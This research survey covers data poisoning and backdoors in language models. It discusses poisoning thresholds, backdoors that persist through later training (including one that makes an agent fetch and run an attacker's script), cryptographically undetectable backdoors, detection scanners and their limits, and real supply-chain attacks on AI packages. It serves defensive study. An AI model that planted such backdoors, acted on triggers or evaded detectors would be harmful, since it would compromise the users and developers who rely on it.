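*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Earlier work had measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%, which made large models look safe because 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could place.

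Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each token. A perplexity of 100 means the typical token had a 1% chance of coming next. They judged that the text was noticeably degraded if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

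With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the share works out as follows:

- Poisoned text: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens.
- All training text: 13 billion weights × 20 tokens per weight = 260 billion tokens.
- Share: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000.

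The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text. The share differed between models by a factor of more than 20, but the result was much the same.

One likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, which also helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Boisvert and colleagues' results with poisoned agents loosely fit this pattern, since the number of poisoned examples needed grew much more slowly than the amount of clean data.

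The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it in a pretrained model without further training. Gibberish could disrupt a service, but it wouldn't steal a password, and a more complicated behaviour may need many more examples. The models were also well below frontier size, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages can put a useful backdoor in a leading model. OLMo's full dataset held about two trillion tokens in 2024, nearly eight times what the largest of these models was trained on, and the Qwen model that Fogel and colleagues altered has 176 billion weights.

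The experiment also began with the poisoned documents already in the training data, but a quality filter or a rewriting step would probably remove long runs of random tokens. Graf and colleagues borrow the figure of 250 documents for their estimate, but a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain around 3% as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that the threshold holds for documents that short.

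Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

### What later training leaves behind

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on good example answers, then train it on people's preferences between answers, and often use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive this kind of training, but the backdoor in that experiment came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider on the web can't do.

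Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned text written as conversations between a user and an assistant. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning and preference training. In one, a trigger made models write gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. In another, a trigger made them repeat their instructions, which could leak private information. The third had no trigger and biased models towards a particular product or false claim.

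Only the attack meant to make models obey harmful requests failed. Safety training removed that behavior, although the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models had too little training to learn such a complicated response.

They also reduced the amount of poison in the gibberish attack, which still clearly persisted at 0.001% of the data. That is a million tokens, the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. So, at least for gibberish, a small amount of poison can be enough to plant the behaviour and make it last.

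Ordinary fine-tuning may remove a milder influence. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model favoured the promoted company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning shrank this gap from 19 points to 2.6, which could be chance, since the test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. The attack also has no trigger, so it would not be a backdoor as defined earlier even if it had fully succeeded.

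The best evidence that a useful backdoor can persist through later clean training is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The team pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from a fixed address, and could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

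The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a request from someone at that company without the attacker's involvement. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a software change, which stated that the command belonged with the trigger.

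For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the results after all the later training were:

| Trigger | Sample conversations | Technical documents |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Unusual punctuation | 0.0% | 10.5% |

The plain statements did much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites how a model has learned to answer but not what it has absorbed as fact. The 92.7% figure barely changed at any stage after the first round of fine-tuning. Before that round the backdoor hardly showed, because the raw model had not yet learned the format agents use for commands. A developer who tested only the raw model would probably have missed it.

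These percentages use a looser definition of success than the attack success rates quoted so far, because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared even once. A score of 92.7% could mean that the command appeared in as few as 8% of individual runs, and a score of 10.5% in as few as 0.35%. Even such low rates may be enough for an attacker who gets many chances, since a busy agent can encounter the same trigger hundreds of times. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of runs, and the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones.

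The amount of poisoned data is a bigger reservation. The 0.1% rate amounted to 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%, again over 32 tries. They ran this test once, using only the punctuation trigger, which had a 20.0% success rate with the full amount in the same series. Nobody knows how few documents the file-path trigger would need. Even if each document looked innocent, a suspicious developer could also search for half a million documents pointing to the same unfamiliar address.

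Results conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also found larger models more susceptible in most of the model families they tested, though Gemma-2 showed the opposite. But they poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models, so their results are weaker evidence about pretraining. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed proportionally more of the bias from larger models. The difference may depend on what the model has learned, since later training is full of questions and opinions that could dilute a preference for Boeing but contains almost nothing that would contradict a rule about an obscure file path. No one has tested that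 explanation, and the models studied are too small to support firm conclusions about the largest ones.

### The case that poisoning is hard in practice

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, a position paper from February 2025, argue that most of this research overstates the practical threat. Attackers rarely have the access to data that papers give them, developers clean what they collect, and several further stages of training can dilute whatever gets through. The experiments bear on these objections unevenly:

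| Study | Collected | Survives filtering | Learned | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Measured for images, estimated for Wikipedia | Largely avoided for images | Yes, one planted mistake | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Yes, up to 13 billion weights | Not tested with realistic later training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Yes, up to 7 billion weights | Three attacks of four |
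| Graf and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated with public filters | Yes, up to 1.3 billion weights | Mostly not |
| Hu and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Yes, up to 4 billion weights | Yes, depending heavily on the trigger |

The objection that later training would remove the poisoned behaviour has weakened the most. He and colleagues asked for a test in which the attacker could poison only the pretraining data and the behaviour had to survive clean instruction and preference training. Hu and colleagues ran one, with reinforcement learning added, and the backdoor survived, so it's no longer reasonable to assume that later training will remove a backdoor. The objection still applies to some behaviours, since the harmful-request attack and the preference for one company both largely disappeared. Many developers also add a middle stage of training on higher-quality data, and Hu and colleagues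 say its effect on poison is unknown.

The position paper cites the data cleaning for Meta's Llama models, whose developers removed unsafe text and then applied simple rules and trained quality filters. The Dolma 3 tools clean data in much the same way, and a small fraction of poisoned comments still got through. This is evidence against the claim that cleaning stops such attacks altogether. It doesn't show how well leading companies' undisclosed filters would perform, or whether those companies rewrite their data.

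The objection about access is strongest for attacks that need many poisoned documents. If Hu and colleagues' half a million documents had to be planted through posted comments, about 4% of which survived in Graf and colleagues' measurements, the attacker would need nearly 13 million successful posts. Even the 2,500 documents that produced a barely working backdoor would require about 63,000. An attacker could instead publish whole pages on their own websites, but none of these studies measured how many of those pages would reach the training data. Graf and colleagues note that groups training models in less widely used languages may be easier targets, because there is less other text to dilute the poison.

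The position paper by He and colleagues is also right that the data for later training is much harder to reach, since developers commission it and supervise its writers. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors involved, but say that few people have studied how feasible this is. Laboratory experiments can't settle that question. He and colleagues' further claim that companies can easily check the small datasets they use to adapt a model looks weaker, because the best filter in Boisvert and colleagues' tests missed almost a third of the poisoned examples.

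Only developers can test the attack at full scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, varying the amount of poisoned data, and check which backdoors remain at the end.

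## Tests of whether a hidden backdoor can be found

The lack of confirmed weight backdoors in released models is reassuring only if people have checked many models with methods that work. Theorists have proved that no practical test could find certain backdoors, and researchers who plant backdoors in language models and then look for them have had mixed results.

### Backdoors that no test can find

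*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But a dishonest company could build the model so that a tiny change to any application guarantees approval, then sell customers the secret method for making it.

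In their definition, honest training produces a model h that answers yes or no. The attacker's training produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from h. Trying every possible key, for example, is not efficient because it would take impossibly long.

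Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The owner of the secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature belongs to a message, but cannot produce a valid signature for a new one. The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by some less important digits z, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and adds a signature check to the model:

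h̃(m, z) = the attacker's answer, if z is a valid signature for m;

h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces z with the signature for m. A tester without the secret key will almost certainly never find a valid signature, no matter how many inputs they try. If each message had a single valid signature of 128 bits, a random guess would be right about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Seeing some of the attacker's triggered inputs would not help, because a signature for one message is useless for another.

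This method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the method hides the backdoor only from someone who tests inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the weights still couldn't find a trigger, but might notice the mechanism that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise.

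Their second construction holds up even against someone who inspects every weight and all the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, which computes

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, and bᵢ is a random shift. Both stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure, except that the numbers in gᵢ are not truly random. The attacker chooses them so that, for a secret list k, every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

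To anyone without the key k, the numbers look random. The proof shows that telling them apart from random numbers would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another shallow network, based on a different hardness assumption. In the cosine version, though, anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

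### How far the proofs apply to language models

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume it may contain a backdoor. That is reasonable for classifiers, but the proofs do not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The result about inspecting weights covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them over very many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive such training.

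"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that signature-based backdoors can survive further training. It proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but ordinary training no longer changes it. In practice, this might give the attacker away, since a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would find that it never learned anything.

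The attacker in these proofs also builds the model directly, whereas most experimental backdoors in language models come from poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". A defender with similar labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that also recognises triggers. So an attacker cannot use examples to teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from them.

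Kaneko tested whether a hidden backdoor can be found, using four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers. When the secret rule depended on the size of one number in the list, the attacker's models applied it with 86–94% accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all sixteen numbers using a secret key, both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than guessing.

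The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which defenders usually lack. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. This worked well for simple triggers, but needed more computation and eventually became unreliable as the triggers got more complicated. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that internal features separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

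Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly. He cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. An attacker could therefore give a language model a backdoor whose trigger nobody else could practically work out, even by reading all the weights. An inspector might still notice that something about the weights was unusual.

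### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are impossible to find, a user might instead try to disable any that are present. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of an input, each with a little noise added, and averaging the answers. An input slightly changed to trigger the backdoor is then likely to get the same answer as the original. The user has to add enough noise to mask the attacker's change, but too much makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

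Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed this idea further by proving that users can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor they cannot detect, without looking inside the model. Their method relies on a pattern in the correct answers, such as a linear rule f, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and r instead of x, which the attacker may have prepared, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input looks random on its own, so the attacker cannot make either one a trigger.

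No such rule is known for what a coding agent should write next. Other researchers are trying to remove unknown backdoors from language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, tries to use internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether making a model unlearn one backdoor could help remove others.

### The TrojAI programme

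The longest-running effort to test detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and independent testers ran them on clean and tampered models that the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

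The teams relied mainly on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast, and it did best on small models when the detector had other models to compare them with. It became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's responses to search for an input that makes it misbehave. It needed far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models got larger. Detectors built for images often failed on language, and adapting them took substantial work.

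The programme also found what the report calls "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted but that an attacker could exploit like a backdoor. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Detection is harder as a result, because a scanner may find an input that makes a model give wrong outputs without showing that anyone tampered with the model.

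The programme's teams didn't solve trojan removal either. Their methods could weaken a trojan, but defenders could not be sure that none of it remained.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call "an unsolved security challenge". A trigger can be an abstract idea or a feature of the whole conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. Success with image classifiers is therefore little comfort to someone downloading a language model. But the Reese report is dated 23 January 2026, less than two weeks before Microsoft published a scanner designed to get around the problem of too many inputs.

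### Microsoft's scanner

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different triggers of five tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid searching them all by getting the model to produce likely candidates. Microsoft's own account describes three "signatures" of a backdoored model.

One signature of a backdoor appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them, which appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention. The model's output also became more predictable, because a backdoor that always produces the same sentence leaves few options for the next word.

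Another sign of poisoning is that models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message, it often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

The third is that inputs other than the exact trigger can set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Other models were less easily triggered, with no clear relation to size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. This helps a defender, who may need to recover only part of the trigger.

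The scanner uses these signatures in four steps:

1. It gives the model the formatting markers and collects 510 continuations, using different settings for how the model picks each word.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar continuations together and looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the last step.
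4. It adds those ten to more prompts and measures whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers. If one does, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Leaving out some corrections for empty or repetitive answers, the score in step 3 for a candidate x is the average over the prompts of

γ · A(x) + δ · H(x) + ζ · D(x).

A(x) is the amount of attention from the rest of the prompt to x. H(x) is the entropy of the output, which is lower when the next word is more predictable. D(x) is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when x is present, so it falls when x makes that answer less likely. The weights on the three parts are γ, δ and ζ. A real trigger should lower all three parts.

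Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 and downloaded the other two. When triggered, 41 of the models repeated a hostile sentence and six wrote insecure code. Both kinds of backdoor came from *Sleeper Agents*.

| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
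| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to produce a fixed sentence and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Among the eight-billion-parameter Llama models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan also needed a description of what the backdoor did.

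Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. On a site the size of Hugging Face, even a 1% rate would produce 20,000 false alarms across two million clean models.

The backdoors were also probably easier to find than an attacker's would be. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so training strongly favoured memorising it. On average, 42% to 95% of what a model leaked included the trigger, depending on the model and the task. Boisvert and colleagues planted working backdoors by poisoning a much smaller share of the examples, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find one of those.

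An outside test suggests that leakage depends heavily on the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers collected 512 continuations without giving the model a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. They did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, which was built to find fixed phrases rather than a style of writing. Still, the scanner's later steps can do little if the model does not leak the trigger.

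Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude triggers that depend on context from their study. They also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, so the results do not cover direct edits such as Lazarus. Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

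### Searching when the attacker's aim is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test collection of about 800 backdoored models, with one billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively in general or about a particular person. Some had a fixed trigger such as the word "pls", while others responded to a style of writing or to any mention of the person.

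The defender in these tests has the model's weights and knows what the attacker wanted to achieve, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. This is realistic for an outside auditor, because an attacker could delete the poisoned data and a developer may never publish an earlier version.

In an accompanying post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared three ways to recover the trigger, using a few hundred of the models. Two used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which repeatedly changes the end of a prompt to make the model more likely to give a chosen kind of answer. The standard version rewarded text that made the model begin a compliant reply, and the other also rewarded text that suppressed the model's internal signal for refusing. Neither recovered a planted trigger, though they did find ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a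 model to ignore its restrictions whether or not it has a backdoor.

The third method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It measures how much adding a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing. Hughes and colleagues expected a jailbreak to weaken the refusal but leave it dependent on those weights, and a planted trigger to disconnect the refusal from them. The comparison is not entirely even, because this method scanned a list of candidate tokens while the other two had to write their own text. Still, the results suggest that finding an input that makes a model misbehave is much easier than finding the trigger the attacker planted.

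A simpler approach is to try every candidate trigger. *ToxScreen* added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to around 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but a real defender would not know to put the trigger on the list. Guessing longer phrases quickly becomes impractical, because testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million responses and there are 576 million possible pairs.

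Many unrelated tokens also made the backdoored models described in the post comply with harmful requests. In one four-billion-parameter model, the planted trigger was only around the middle of the ranking. A defender could tell that something was wrong with such a model without being able to identify the cause.

This was one of several side effects that led Hughes and colleagues to criticise the usual experimental backdoors as unrealistic. They argue that cheap fine-tuning often damages a model so much that nobody would deploy it. Their backdoored models scored about the same as cleanly fine-tuned ones on three standard benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 10. They also think it unrealistic that experiments nearly always pair one specific phrase with one specific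 behaviour, given how well newer models can recognise the situation they are in.

The criticism matters for both detection and cost. If detection methods struggle with crude backdoors, they will probably do worse against careful ones. The demonstrations that cost less than $100 may also understate the price of a backdoor that would pass a normal audit. But the side effects would be harder to spot in practice than in the experiment. The researchers measured the shift on TruthfulQA against a clean version of the same model, which the defender in their scenario does not have. An auditor who saw only the tampered model might mistake a low score for a weakness of the original. Lazarus is also a partial exception to the criticism, since the edited models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

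### Whether a defender must know the aim

Microsoft says its scanner needs no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Hughes and colleagues claim that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible without that knowledge.

The first reason given for why hidden backdoors are hard to find is that language models have many harmless behaviours that look like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A scanner that searched for any sudden change in behaviour would report thousands of these. The second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who does not know what to look for has no evidence to work from.

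The second reason does not always hold. Bullwinkel and colleagues found traces of backdoors in models that had not seen the trigger since training, because the models leaked their poisoned examples. Such leakage may not happen with every backdoor, but it happened often enough for them to find most of the backdoors they tested.

The first reason is harder to answer, and Microsoft's scanner only partly answers it. The scanner's first two steps don't require knowing what the attacker wanted. But in the last step, the researchers used a different measure for each backdoor. For the fixed sentence, they checked whether answers to different questions became alike, and for insecure code, they counted security flaws. They also weighted the attention and entropy scores differently for the two tasks. Someone looking for a backdoor that made a model favour one company's products would need a third measure.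 Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could design measures for other behaviours.

A defender could list possible harms, such as leaking passwords or weakening code, and test for each. This wouldn't require knowing the attacker's plan, but it would miss any behaviour that nobody thought to list.

A clean scan is also limited evidence because researchers have built backdoors that passed published checks.

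### Comparing weights and signing models

A user who has a trustworthy copy of the original model can check a downloaded copy for tampering by comparing the two files' checksums. This works against any backdoor that someone added later, however well hidden, because the user doesn't need to understand what the weights do.

A difference is less informative, because compressing a model changes almost all its weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can too. Most of the altered copies on Hugging Face would therefore fail the comparison for innocent reasons. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies comparing a fine-tuned model with its original as a way to detect backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that the weights can reveal the trigger itself. Its example is a small model trained to give the correct capital city even when the user suggests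 a wrong one, but to agree with the user if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". A method that worked reliably on such models would help check modified copies, as long as the original was clean.

Model signing helps users identify the original copy of a model. It uses the same kind of digital signature that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used to hide a backdoor. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the files are exactly those the holder of the secret key signed. This would expose a file that an intruder had replaced on a hosting site, unless the intruder had also stolen the secret key. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe signing as a first step that provides a basic form of integrity.

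Nobody seems to publish figures on how many models are signed, or how many users verify signatures or compare weights. A signature protects only people who check it, and none of the model's users had commented on the mismatched checksum that Gu and colleagues found in 2017. Signing is also of limited use for the compressed and fine-tuned copies that many people download. A volunteer who makes a copy could sign it, but the signature would show only who made it, and users may know nothing about that person.

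Neither signatures nor fingerprints help if the original developer is the attacker. The developer would sign the backdoored model, so the signature would be valid, and every faithful copy would match the model's fingerprint. They also fail if an honest developer trained the model on poisoned data, because the backdoor was there before anyone computed a fingerprint.

To deal with these cases, users would need evidence about how the model was made. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose cryptographic records that let a developer prove whether a particular document was in the training data. Investigators could use such a record to check a document they already suspected, but not to identify which documents were malicious. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a more ambitious approach, in which the developer proves that the training followed an agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover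 the random numbers used, because their second construction tampers only with those. Producing it would take considerably more work than the training alone. This approach suits a customer who specifies the data and method and pays someone else to do the computing, but people who download an open-weight model have usually specified neither.

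## Reported attacks on AI software packages and model hosting sites

Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into the software that AI developers install, mostly to steal passwords or computing power. None of the attacks below is known to have changed a model's weights. Some of the best accounts come from the hijacked projects and from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages.

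### A false PyTorch package

In 2022 the developers of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training neural networks, published a nightly test version that needed a package called torchtriton. They kept torchtriton on their own server but had not registered the name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In December someone else registered it and uploaded a malicious package under that name. Python's installer chose the PyPI package over the real one, so the attacker didn't have to steal a password or break into any system.

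According to PyTorch, people who installed the test version on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December received the false package. When a program loaded the package, it copied the user's login keys, the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It then sent out this data by hiding it in website-address lookups, much as Haryati and Zychlinski's backdoored model did in a later experiment. PyTorch's developers found out on 30 December. They withdrew the test versions that needed torchtriton and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

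The stable version of PyTorch never installed the false package, and the test version did not load it unless a programmer asked for it. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reports that the package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but nobody had verified this. If the claim is true, the incident was an experiment that went much too far. Either way, it showed that a stranger could get code onto AI developers' machines by registering a package name.

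### Hijacking a real package

Two years later an attacker compromised releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the attack to the project's automated build system on GitHub, which kept a cache of files to save time. The attacker tampered with the cache, and the system then built two releases with malicious code that was not in the project's source code. Two days after the developers removed those releases, the attacker published two more directly, using an old access token (a password for programs) that nobody had revoked.

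*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024), by Schulz, Tracey and colleagues at HiddenLayer, describes how malicious code in the Ultralytics package mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious release was available for about twelve hours. The second appeared about three and a half hours after the first was removed and stayed up for an hour. One of the two later malicious releases stayed up for about eight hours.

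*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) says that users reported the compromise. One user found that the code on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub, and another that their processor was running at 100%. The payload mined cryptocurrency, which is easy to notice because it uses so much processing power. A payload that used less might have gone undetected for longer.

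PyPI also had signed records of how the project's build system had published the first two releases. Investigators could tell that the attacker had switched methods because the later two had no such records. The records did not protect anyone during the attack because installers did not yet check them. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once installers do.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

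LiteLLM lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface, so a machine running it often holds passwords for several AI services. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say they believe attackers stole the project's publishing passwords through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system checked each release with the newest version of Trivy, which attackers had already tampered with. The scanner ran in the same environment as the passwords, so it could read them. On 24 March the attackers used the stolen passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

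The malware searched for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then sent what it found to an address that looked like LiteLLM's. On a cluster, it also tried to install itself on every machine. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the company discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. The malware ran every time Python started, and it also started Python itself, so it kept launching copies until a FutureSearch machine crashed. An engineer then tracked down the cause with help from Claude Code. The new version had come in through a code editor add-on, and the company had not installed it deliberately.

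The accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, passes on a count by Daniel Hnyk, who found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The download rates are closer than the totals:

- Hnyk: 46,996 / 46 ≈ 1,020 downloads a minute.
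- PyPI: 119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute.

Most of the gap therefore comes from counting different lengths of time. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI runs the site and quarantined the package. LiteLLM also told users to check their systems if they had installed or upgraded the package in the five hours or so after the first upload.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. The stolen data is a better measure of the scale. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A link to a company's domain doesn't prove that the attackers got into its systems,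 but it does mean that the theft reached well beyond a few hobbyists.

The malware spread quickly because many users let their software install the newest version of LiteLLM automatically. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations worked this way. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image specified a fixed version, so people who used it were safe.

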